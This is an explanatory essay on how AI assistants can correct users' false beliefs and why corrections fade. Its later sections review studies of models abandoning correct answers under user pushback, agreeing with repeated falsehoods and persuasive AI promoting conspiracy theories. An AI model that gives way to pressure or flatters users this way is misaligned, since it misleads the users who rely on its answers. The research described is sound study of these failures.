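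An assistant should also adjust the aim of these conversations before copying it. The researchers instructed the model to lower belief, which suits a theory known to be false, but they point out that early suspicions sometimes turn out to be right. If a user asks about an event that happened yesterday, the assistant should try to bring the user's confidence into line with the evidence, which may mean saying that nobody knows yet.

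### Ask, answer, concede, stop

When a user writes only "I don't believe you," the assistant should ask why they doubt the correction, because a general rebuttal may miss the point that convinced them. The earlier warning against asking people to justify a mistaken belief applies less here, because a user who objects probably already has a reason.

The conspiracy experiments give some reassurance that asking users for their reasons won't strengthen their belief. All participants wrote down their evidence before the AI replied, and their belief still fell. In *Just the Facts*, people who rated their belief after elaborating on their evidence averaged 80.5, and those who rated it beforehand averaged 82.5, so elaborating did not detectably strengthen belief. But both groups had already briefly explained their view, so the comparison can't rule out harm from the first request for reasons. The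 assistant should ask for reasons only when a user has objected without giving any. The antibiotics user has already given one, the timing of their recovery.

If a user believes antibiotics cured their viral infection because their fever went away after they took them, the assistant should address that timing. The user has already read that antibiotics don't act on viruses, and repeating it won't explain why the fever went away when it did. Choosing what to answer is harder when a user gives several reasons. The assistant can ask which one matters most to them, or answer the one the others depend on.

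The assistant should also say which parts of the objection are true, more for accuracy than for persuasion. When Costello and colleagues analysed the conversations in *Just the Facts*, belief fell further where the AI's first message relied more on evidence and sources, but finding common ground and validating the person's feelings made no detectable difference. Insincere praise therefore doesn't help, but an honest concession shows exactly where the disagreement lies. The parent in the HPV thread may be right that their child isn't having sex, but is wrong to conclude that the vaccine can wait, because it works best before any exposure to the virus.

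A reply to the antibiotics user could read:

> You did get better soon after starting the tablets, but the timing doesn't show that they cured you. A flu fever usually lasts three or four days, and you started the tablets after three, so it was probably about to pass anyway. If you also had a bacterial infection, the tablets may have helped with that. You and your doctor would learn more from a flu test this time than from last year's recovery.

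If the user still disagrees and offers nothing new, the assistant should stop arguing. It can say that it sees the evidence differently and move on to whatever the user needs. No experiment has tested when to stop, but the single-message result suggests that a good first answer provides most of the benefit. People are also more likely to leave a longer exchange. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1% of participants assigned to the full conversation dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those who got one message. Ordinary users can leave more easily because they have no study to finish.

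An assistant can stop arguing without agreeing with the user. If it says "you may be right" just to avoid conflict, it withdraws a correction that it still has good reason to believe.

### When pressing on becomes unwanted persuasion

Some would argue that an assistant should keep trying to change the user's mind. False beliefs about vaccines or medicines can injure people, including people outside the conversation. The experiments suggest that these conversations change minds mainly through evidence, which a user can inspect and reject. They also suggest that an AI can be open about its purpose, since people who knew it would try to persuade them changed their minds about as much as people who didn't.

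An assistant that drops every disputed correction could be serving its maker's interest in keeping customers rather than respecting the user. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand notes that commercial models are also meant to produce replies that people like, and that it is unclear how far they will correct users instead of flattering them.

AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, though later corrections reversed the rise. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that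 argued against it. Feeling that a conversation was helpful therefore doesn't protect a user from a persistent assistant that is wrong.

Consent is another difficulty. Someone who asks which medicine to request hasn't agreed to a debate, and Ballot and colleagues' participants felt that an AI put more pressure on their freedom than a supposed human did. Tang and colleagues see no settled rule about when a chatbot may ethically try to persuade people. They find undisclosed bots especially troubling, but take some encouragement from finding that an openly labeled bot could still correct a myth. The question will come up more often if bots start replying to people who never addressed them, and Rand expects debunking bots on X and Facebook soon.

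The two sides differ less in practice than in principle, because an assistant may lose little by giving up persuasion as a goal. In *Just the Facts*, the AI lowered belief about as much when instructed to inform people as when instructed to persuade them. Given the uncertainty, informing could be up to about 4 points less effective, which is a modest loss to accept to avoid setting out to persuade people who came for help.

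An assistant that informs users can still mislead them by picking only the facts that suit its case, so accuracy has to be a separate requirement. When Costello and colleagues told models promoting conspiracy theories to provide only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting them. An assistant correcting a user should also include relevant evidence for the user's view, as the reply about antibiotics does by mentioning a bacterial infection.

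Once the assistant has stopped arguing, it has good reason to return to the subject if the user brings a new argument or is about to do something dangerous because of the false belief. In the second case, one clear warning about the action is enough. If the disagreement turns out to be about values, the assistant has nothing left to correct. For example, a parent who knows the evidence on a vaccine but weighs its small risks differently has not made a factual mistake.

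Suppose the antibiotics user ends the argument by asking for help with a message to their doctor. The assistant can write one that describes the symptoms, mentions last year's recovery and asks whether antibiotics or an antiviral would help. It shouldn't require the user to admit to being wrong first, and it shouldn't write that antibiotics cured their flu.

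## Keeping a correction from fading

The antibiotics user may accept the correction today, then catch flu again next winter with last year's tablets still in the cupboard. Many experiments on how to word corrections measure belief only minutes afterwards. That is long enough if the user is about to message their doctor, but not if they will need the information in a year. Researchers who test people again days or months later usually find fading, the partial return of the mistaken belief.

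### How fast belief returns

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, asked 93 students to rate 20 common myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10. Straight after each rating, the students learned whether the claim was true. Half of the verdicts were brief, only labelling the claim true or false and restating it, while the other half added three or four sentences of explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the brief correction would be that playing Mozart to children doesn't raise their IQ, and the detailed one would add that a popular book had misrepresented the original study, which tested neither infants nor IQ.

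Separate groups rated the claims again immediately, after half an hour or after a week. Belief in the myths fell sharply and was still low after half an hour, but had partly returned after a week. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 109 people aged 50 to 87, and belief rose further between one week and three. On average, belief stayed below its original level throughout.

Detailed corrections lowered belief more than brief ones, especially after a long delay. Among the students, this advantage clearly grew over time only on questions that required them to draw conclusions from the claims. Among the older participants, it also grew in their stated beliefs. Martel and colleagues had found that the depth of an explanation made little difference to people's immediate responses, so the main benefit of an explanation may come later.

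The comparison had only about 30 people per group, and the brief corrections repeated the myth once more than the detailed ones did, which may account for part of the difference. People aged 65 and over also held on to detailed corrections no better than brief ones after the longer delays.

The effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 faded more completely. In surveys of about 2,400 Americans and 3,100 Britons in 2020, political scientists randomly assigned people to read either four fact-checks or four unrelated articles. One fact-check rejected the claim that antibiotics work against the coronavirus. The fact-checks immediately reduced the perceived accuracy of the false claims by about 30% in the United States and 45% in Britain. By the next survey, about five weeks later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. Given the margins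 of error, at most about a quarter of the original effect could have remained in the United States and a third in Britain.

In that next survey, a randomly chosen half of the participants read the fact-checks, including some who had already read them. A second reading worked about as well as a first. The researchers questioned the Americans again seven months later and found no consistent sign that either one or two readings had a lasting effect. Nobody measured belief between those surveys, so the effect of two readings might still last longer than the effect of one over a few weeks.

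### Forgetting, exposure and motivation

The simplest explanation for fading is that people forget the correction sooner than the claim, which fits the retrieval-failure account. They may also come across the claim again, in the news or from a friend, or lose their motivation to reject it. Someone who has just read a correction may want to be accurate, or to please the researchers, but a month later may go back to believing what suits them.

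In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to separate forgetting from a loss of conviction. They gave 410 Americans corrections of 16 false claims, each with an explanation and a reputable source. Another 202 people received no corrections. Immediately afterwards and again a month later, those who read the corrections rated their belief in each claim and said whether the researchers had presented it as true or false. The table shows how often people believed a false claim, as a percentage of all their answers. The third row is the total minus the two published categories.

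| What people believed and remembered | Immediately | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the claim but remembered the verdict "false" | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Believed the claim and remembered the verdict as "true" | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| Believed the claim and were unsure of the verdict | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| All who believed the claim | 11.7% | 27.4% |

The whole increase came from people who misremembered the verdict or were unsure of it. The share who remembered the correction and rejected it did not rise, though it should have if people had mainly lost their motivation.

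This is good evidence for forgetting, but not proof. Someone who has come to believe a claim again may guess that the researchers had called it true, in which case the belief would cause the false memory rather than result from it. The order of the belief and memory questions made no difference, but that doesn't rule out guessing, because people could guess in either order.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues also report that memory explained 66% of the differences between people in how much of their belief returned. That figure is adjusted for imprecise measurement. Without the adjustment, the correlation is 0.58, which means memory explained about a third of the differences.

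Neither this study nor the COVID-19 surveys recorded what people had read in the meantime, so seeing the false claims again could have caused some of the false memories. It might also help explain why the effects of the fact-checks faded so thoroughly, since the false claims were circulating widely during the pandemic. But the studies differed in too many other ways for us to tell by comparing them. A better test would show the claim again to a random subset of people during the interval and compare how much belief returned in them and in the rest.

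The evidence for lost motivation is weaker. The COVID-19 fact-checks faded in Britain as well as in the United States, where the pandemic was more politically divisive. Earlier research cited by Swire-Thompson and colleagues also found that people with a stake in a false claim were no quicker than others to return to it. However, most of the claims in their own study were not emotional, and corrections may fade differently for beliefs that people badly want to keep.

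Familiarity may also matter less than it first appeared. In the 2017 experiments, people retained newly confirmed facts better than corrections of myths over the first week. Swire and colleagues suggested that familiarity makes a true claim easier to accept and a false one harder to reject. But the ratings of the myths had further to move, since the students initially rated the myths 6.0 on average, six points from complete disbelief, and the facts 5.7, 4.3 points from complete belief.

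When Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared eight false and eight true claims for which people's beliefs had similar room to change, most of the difference in fading disappeared. After a month, people had lost about 49% of the initial change in belief for the false claims and 37% for the true ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An assistant should therefore expect users to forget its confirmations of surprising facts as well as its corrections.

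### Confident mistakes

In 2001, Butterfield and Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions and how confident they were in each answer, then told them the correct one. On a later test, people were most likely to have corrected the errors they had made with high confidence, which Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected to be the hardest to correct. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. Someone who was certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more likely to remember learning that it is Canberra than someone who was guessing.

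Surprise is one likely reason. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, had people listen for faint tones while they read the right answers. People missed more tones when they had just learned that a confident answer was wrong, which suggests that the correction took more of their attention. In the month-long study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who were more surprised by the corrections regained slightly less of their old beliefs, although surprise accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much belief returned.

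In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), people answered science questions, learned the right answers and retook the test either immediately or a week later. After a week, they were still more likely to correct their confident errors than less confident ones. But when they failed to correct an error, they were more likely to repeat their old answer if they had originally been confident in it. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010), a dissertation, instead reports that confident errors stayed corrected a week later.

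The two findings can both be true. A surprising correction is easier to remember, but a confident person who forgets it has a strong old answer to fall back on, while someone who was guessing doesn't. These experiments used quiz questions, and people rarely have a reason to defend a wrong quiz answer, so the results may not apply to firm beliefs about topics like vaccines. When a user is confident about an ordinary factual mistake, the assistant should still correct it, and the user's confidence is a reason to repeat the correction later.

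### Help in the moment and ability later

An assistant could also teach users to recognise false claims themselves, so that they need it less. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations that correct people also teach them to judge for themselves. Sixty-seven people from the United States and Britain completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, which had instructions to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

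People were on average 21 percentage points more accurate after discussing an item than before, but they did not carry this improvement over to new items. In week 4, their accuracy on new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of the session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower, but that difference was not statistically significant.

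The results support the title's claim that the conversations built no lasting skill. They don't show that AI made people worse, because no group did the same task without it. Participants may have tired of judging news items, particularly by the end of a 40-minute session. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that a control group would help. They also removed the six items that the AI had misjudged beforehand, so people would probably gain less from an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

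The study provides little evidence about whether the corrections themselves faded, because the analysis left out the two items that later sessions repeated from the previous session. The finding matters because a user who learns from an assistant that one picture is fake may not have learned how to spot the next one, just as the flu patient may accept the correction and then ask for antibiotics for a cold.

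When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they did no better during the conversation. This evidence is weak because the researchers examined many conversational strategies and the result only just reached statistical significance. The AI also didn't ask these questions at random, so it may have asked more of them of people who were already good at the task.

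### Correcting a claim before people meet it

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested whether the protection from an AI's warning could last. Just before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters either read an article written by GPT-4o or talked to a chatbot running the same model. For some, the material refuted two rumors about ineligible voters or inaccurate voter rolls. For the control group, it covered neutral topics such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real published articles that made the false claims. After the election, 4,385 participants answered the survey questions again, one to three weeks after the first survey.

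The table shows how much the refutations changed people's answers compared with the control group, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Immediately | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumors that the AI had refuted | –0.32 | –0.20 |
| Belief in rumors on the other topic | –0.48 | –0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08, not statistically significant |

The effect on the refuted rumors was about a third smaller after the election, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether it faded. The effects were small from the start. The articles raised belief in the rumors by about 0.19 points without a refutation and lowered it by about 0.13 points with one.

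The gain in confidence in the vote count may have disappeared for a reason unrelated to memory. After Trump won, Republicans' confidence in the count rose by an amount much larger than the effect of the refutations. Linegar and colleagues found no clear difference between the article and the chatbot, but only about a tenth of the participants received the article, so the experiment could not detect a small difference.

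The AI's material named the rumors and explained what was wrong with them, whereas the "false" tags in Brashier and colleagues' experiments gave no reasons. This difference may explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier finding that advance warnings do little. Many participants had also probably heard the rumors before, since average belief was already 4.7 out of 10, so the warning was partly an ordinary correction for them. An assistant that knows a user is about to read a misleading article can therefore usefully refute a specific claim in advance.

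### Reminders, practice and notes

Including a reason in the original correction is both the best-supported measure and the easiest. In the 2017 experiments, written explanations helped corrected beliefs last. There is also some support from research on AI, where conversations that used detailed evidence to argue against conspiracy theories seemed to keep their effect for two months.

When the subject comes up again, the assistant should repeat the correction. Both Swire and colleagues and Swire-Thompson and colleagues recommend repetition, but neither tested it, and none of the AI experiments here did either. In the COVID-19 surveys, a second fact-check restored the effect of the first without making it stronger. An assistant should therefore worry less about how often it repeats a correction than about when. The best time is just before the user acts on the old belief. If the antibiotics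 user returns next winter and asks how to get the tablets again, the assistant could write:

> Antibiotics won't help if this is flu, because a virus causes it. You got better after taking them last time, but the flu had probably run its course. An antiviral works best within two days of your first symptoms, so I'd ask your doctor about one today.

The reminder includes the user's old reason for believing in the tablets, because the user may remember their recovery better than the assistant's explanation of it. An assistant needs access to the earlier conversation to write this reminder. Without that access, it can still correct the premise as if for the first time. The assistant shouldn't bring up the tablets in unrelated conversations, where a reminder would be tiresome and pointless.

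An assistant can also ask the user to recall or apply the correction, which memory researchers call retrieval practice. Andrew Butler, one of the psychologists who worked on the 2011 experiment on confident errors, told Duke Today (2012) that students who practise retrieving the right answer may avoid slipping back to the wrong one. His suggestion comes from research on learning in general. The nearest evidence from AI is the weak link between guiding questions and later accuracy in the news study, so retrieval practice is promising but still needs testing with assistants.

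Asking a user to repeat a correction immediately probably won't help much, because they can copy it from the screen. The practice has to come after a delay and, preferably, require the user to apply the correction to a new case. A tutoring assistant could ask a biology student the following week whether antibiotics would help with a cold, then confirm or correct the answer straight away so that the student doesn't practise the mistake. Most other users haven't asked for a quiz, so the assistant can build the practice into their task instead. For example, if a program crashes again after the assistant has withdrawn its theory about a memory shortage, the assistant can ask the user what they ruled out last time before suggesting the next check.

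A written note may be more useful than either measure, because the user can read it instead of having to remember. None of these experiments tested notes, with or without AI, so the case for them rests on the evidence that forgetting causes much of the fading. They may be especially useful to people over 65, who seem to gain less from explanations. The note should be somewhere the user will see it when making the decision. For the crashing program, that could be a comment in the code. The flu patient could keep this one with their medicines:

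> Antibiotics won't treat flu, because a virus causes it. I got better after taking them last year, but that doesn't show they worked. If I get flu, I should ask the doctor about an antiviral within two days of the first symptoms. I should get medical help quickly if I have trouble breathing, or if I start to recover and then get worse.

For advice that may change, the assistant should add the date and a source so that the user can check it later. If the assistant later discovers a mistake in its correction, it should also ask the user to change any note they made of it, since they may otherwise keep relying on the mistake.

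## Deciding whether the assistant's own answer was wrong

An assistant can discover a mistake by checking its own answer or through a user's objection. When checking, it may overlook an error that it would catch in someone else's answer. When a user objects, it may give up a right answer just because the user disagrees, which researchers call capitulation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) argues that this is worrying because the user who doubts a correct answer is also the one least able to notice that the retraction is wrong.

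### Checking without help

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own answers to reasoning problems often failed to improve them without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some of the gains in studies before Huang's had depended on answer keys, so the models had not found their mistakes alone.

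Reviewing an answer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 freely downloadable models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without any new information. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models in reading comprehension, 10 of 28 in school mathematics and 9 of 26 in causal inference. On the reading test, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right ones to wrong ones. Pushing models harder to change their answers made the results worse, because the additional changes spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

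Some models scored much higher on the second attempt. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% in mathematics, although it also changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. But 17.4% is a very low score for school-level problems, so the second attempt may have helped mainly by giving the model another chance to solve them.

Review works best when the model has something to check its answer against. Stav and colleagues gave five models logic puzzles that required setting each variable in a long formula to true or false so that the whole formula was true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Reviewing their answers removed an average of 66% of the models' errors, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of the puzzles. But on a set of expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions and changed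 a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%, for a net gain of about one percentage point.

An assistant should therefore focus on checks that can clearly show an error, such as running the code, redoing the sum, or comparing a quotation with its source. Rereading a paragraph to see whether it still seems right is a much weaker test.

### Missing its own mistakes

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't use what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer was in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

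Tsui measures this blind spot by comparing how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's message and when it is in the model's own reply. With very simple errors, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 99.7% of the time in the first case but only 42.7% in the second, a relative drop of 57%. The average drop across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often several models recovered from errors in their own replies, with and without the added word, and how often a reasoning version of the same model did.

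| Model | Ordinary version | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical answer in the usual collections of example conversations contains no "wait", "but" or similar sign of a change of mind, because people write and prefer polished answers. Examples generated by reasoning models typically contain dozens of these signs. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%, even though most of the test was about mathematics and hardly any of the examples were.

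This is the main change since 2023. Developers have also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach models to check and correct their answers. A current reasoning model may therefore do much of its reviewing before the user sees anything. That may be why Stav and colleagues found only small gains from asking the strongest model they tested to review its answers again.

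The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, many of which the models would rarely make, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Showing a model its own answer as if someone else had written it is an easy check, but on this evidence it will miss most real mistakes. Every item in the main tests contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

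### When a model takes an answer back

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked inside models to find out why they so rarely withdraw a wrong answer unprompted. They used mistakes that a model had the knowledge to recognise. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might wrongly answer Hillary Clinton. Yang and Jia kept the example if the model gave her birthplace correctly when asked separately. They then let the model continue writing after its wrong answer to see whether it would withdraw the answer.

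The three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, usually didn't withdraw their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B did best, withdrawing about a quarter of its wrong answers on questions like this one. On questions asking for a celebrity's child, Olmo 2 7B withdrew only 1.5% of its wrong answers. When the models withdrew an answer, it was wrong at least 77% of the time, so they were not withdrawing answers at random.

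Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones on 2,400 unrelated quiz questions. When they applied it to the models' own answers, it was poor at predicting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would withdraw it. Models tended to keep a wrong answer when their internal activity resembled that for a true one. Yang and Jia call this internal state the model's belief, and it could conflict with facts that the same model stated correctly when asked separately.

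They then altered the internal state directly, a technique known as steering. Pushing it towards "false" just after the answer made the models withdraw more than 70% of their answers, and pushing it towards "true" reduced withdrawals to almost none. This is good evidence that the state influences retraction rather than merely being correlated with it. But the 70% includes both right and wrong answers, so steering would make an assistant more likely to retract without necessarily improving its choice of what to retract.

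Steering also changed whether the models kept writing. On the questions about people's birthplaces and professions, Llama 3.1 8B stopped straight after its answer in 74% of cases without steering. When steered towards "false", it almost never stopped there, and it often added details, such as the person's birthplace, that could expose the mistake. Adding "Wait" may help for a similar reason, since a model can't correct a reply it has already ended.

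Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because those already retract often, so the low retraction rates don't describe them. The design suggests that any assistant could usefully check an answer by breaking it into narrow questions and answering each one separately. For example, the assistant would ask where Clinton was born rather than whether she fits the request. It is unclear how often this would catch a mistake, because Yang and Jia selected only examples in which the narrow questions exposed the error.

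### How a challenge can lower accuracy

An objection from the user prompts the assistant to review an answer it might not have rechecked otherwise. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and the user responds to every answer with "Are you sure?" The assistant abandons 12 right answers and fixes 10 of its 20 wrong ones. It ends up with 78 right answers, two fewer than before, despite fixing half its mistakes.

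The result depends on how accurate the assistant was to begin with. In this example, it loses 15% of its right answers and fixes 50% of its wrong ones. At the same rates, an assistant that started with 70 right answers out of 100 would rise to about 75, but one that started with 95 would fall to about 83, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, expresses this as a break-even point. If *c* is the share of wrong answers that the assistant fixes when challenged and *k* is the share of right answers it gives up, a challenge raises accuracy only if accuracy started below *c* / (*c* + *k*). Here *c* is 0.50 and *k* is 0.15, so the break-even point is about 77%. The assistant started at 80%, so the challenge lowered its accuracy.

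Lee measured both rates by telling four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after they answered multiple-choice questions. The length of the reply greatly affected the results. The table compares replies of at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words) with replies of up to 1,024.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Accuracy before | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
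|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, academic subjects | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | –1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, academic subjects | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 63% | –2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% | +3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, school science | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | –1.2 |

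When allowed longer replies, the Qwen models fixed far more mistakes, while the share of right answers they lost changed much less. The losses of 1.3 and 1.2 points could be due to chance. Even with long replies, Qwen3 4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident, so uncertainty doesn't explain all the cases where it gave in.

Other small models did much worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, when challenged, changed about 42% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, challenging a model would improve its accuracy only if it had been right less than about 24% of the time.

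These tests challenge right and wrong answers equally, so a challenge is no evidence that the answer is wrong. Real users may object more often when it is. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In the invented example, they would then object to 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. If the assistant still fixed half of those 12 and lost 15% of those 8, its score would rise from 80 to about 85.

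But users can also object more often when the answer is right. An assistant that corrects a popular myth should expect objections from people who believe it, like the user who was sure that antibiotics had cured their flu. Their objections are weaker evidence of a mistake than an objection from a programmer who ran the assistant's code and saw it fail.

### Why models give way

Training seems to create much of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Before this training, the models mostly kept their right answers when asked "Are you sure?" Afterward, they gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The change had appeared by the end of the first stage, in which models learn from example conversations.

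An assistant is more likely to abandon a right answer when the user names a particular wrong one than when the user only expresses doubt. When the user named a wrong answer, most of the assistants in that comparison gave up right answers they had been certain of as readily as ones they had guessed. A model that does this isn't weighing the user's claim as evidence.

Agreement among several speakers also strongly affects whether a model changes its answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers disagreed among themselves. When all six gave the right answer, the models fixed 51.5% of their mistakes, compared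 with 32.7%.

Wrong peers therefore added 47 points of harm, while right peers added only 19 points of benefit. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the mixed group was already pulling the models towards the right answer. Three of its six peers gave that answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. As Qu and colleagues point out, the questions the models had got wrong were probably harder, too.

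The models also varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether the peers were right or wrong. Gemma 2 9B mostly ignored them, but it still abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and fixed only 5.0% of its wrong ones. Asking the models to reflect before giving a final answer made them less likely to change their answers, including wrong ones.

The peers in this experiment were names attached to scripted answers without reasons, so the numbers don't apply directly to a single user who gives an argument. The numbers are most relevant to an assistant that consults several other models. Agreement among those models is not enough reason for the assistant to change its answer, particularly if they could all have made the same mistake.

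### Repetition and current models

A user can also get a model to accept a false claim by repeating it. University of Arizona researchers gave seven models 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first but affirmed 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Overall, it affirmed false claims in 12.3% of its replies, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kelley's *Study*, the university's own account, adds that all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics.

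Those models are now old, and the best current ones resist pressure well on at least one demanding test. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) covers statics, the engineering study of forces on structures at rest. Models had to judge correct solutions despite pushback. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5% of them, GPT-6 Astra 96.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 90.5%.

Slightly older models had more trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems by itself but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions under pushback. Overall, the proprietary models rejected the correct solution in 12.4% of cases where they had solved the problem. Gemini 4 Argon did so least often, at 1.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often, at 25.5%.

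Resisting pressure is only useful if the model also accepts good corrections, since a model that always called the work correct would get a perfect score on confirming correct work. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, measured both abilities in ten commercially hosted models, using questions about computer-generated images. After each answer, a simulated user disagreed, usually naming an alternative that was false if the model had been right and true if it had been wrong. The researchers also measured how often answers changed when the user simply asked for a final answer, and subtracted that rate from the results.

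When users disagreed, the models gave up between 6 and 73 percentage points more of their right answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the hardest to mislead but also the hardest to correct, fixing only 15 points more of its mistakes when users disagreed. Grok 4.6 was almost as hard to mislead and accepted considerably more true corrections, so a model can resist false corrections and still accept true ones.

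The models answered with little or no reasoning, and images may be harder for them than text, so they might do better in an ordinary conversation. Lee's results on short replies suggest the same. Even so, the models differ too much for a developer to assume that a capable model will handle objections well.

### Rechecking after an objection

When a user objects, the assistant should first look for new information in the message, such as a fact about the user's situation, an error message or a document it hadn't seen. Any of these can be a good reason to change the answer. If the user cites a source, the assistant should read it, because Kumar and Chopra's experiment showed that a bare "verified source" label can overturn right answers. If the user offers only confidence or a job title, the assistant has a reason to recheck its answer but not yet a reason to change it.

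The assistant should then recheck its answer against evidence, preferably with a search, a calculation or a test run, and it needs enough room to finish the check. Where possible, it should ask the original question again without the argument that followed, so that the user's certainty doesn't influence the result.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) offers some evidence that a model can answer more accurately once a user's mistaken argument is removed from the conversation. Dutta and colleagues pressed models with repeated false corrections until they adopted a wrong answer, then asked the original question again. Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the argument still in the conversation, and 42 when a neutral exchange replaced it. They found no reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they compared, so removing the argument may help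 some models more than others. Doing so also removes any useful evidence the user has supplied, which the assistant has to put back before it decides whether its answer was wrong.

A developer can't rely on telling the model not to change an answer without a reason. Lee tried that instruction on Qwen3 4B and found no measurable effect. The model gave up 7.3% of its right answers with the instruction and 7.9% without it. The test allowed only short replies, so the instruction might work better if the model could write longer ones. Until someone shows that it does, giving the model the tools and space to check an answer seems a better approach.

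The recheck may show that the answer was right. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The assistant can reply:

> It's Canberra. Sydney is the largest city, which is why people often assume it's the capital. You can check on the Australian Parliament's website that Parliament sits in Canberra.

An assistant doesn't need to apologise for a right answer, though models often do. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 32,340 replies to user challenges from 14 models. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim unchanged. A user who reads "I apologise" could reasonably think the assistant had withdrawn its answer.

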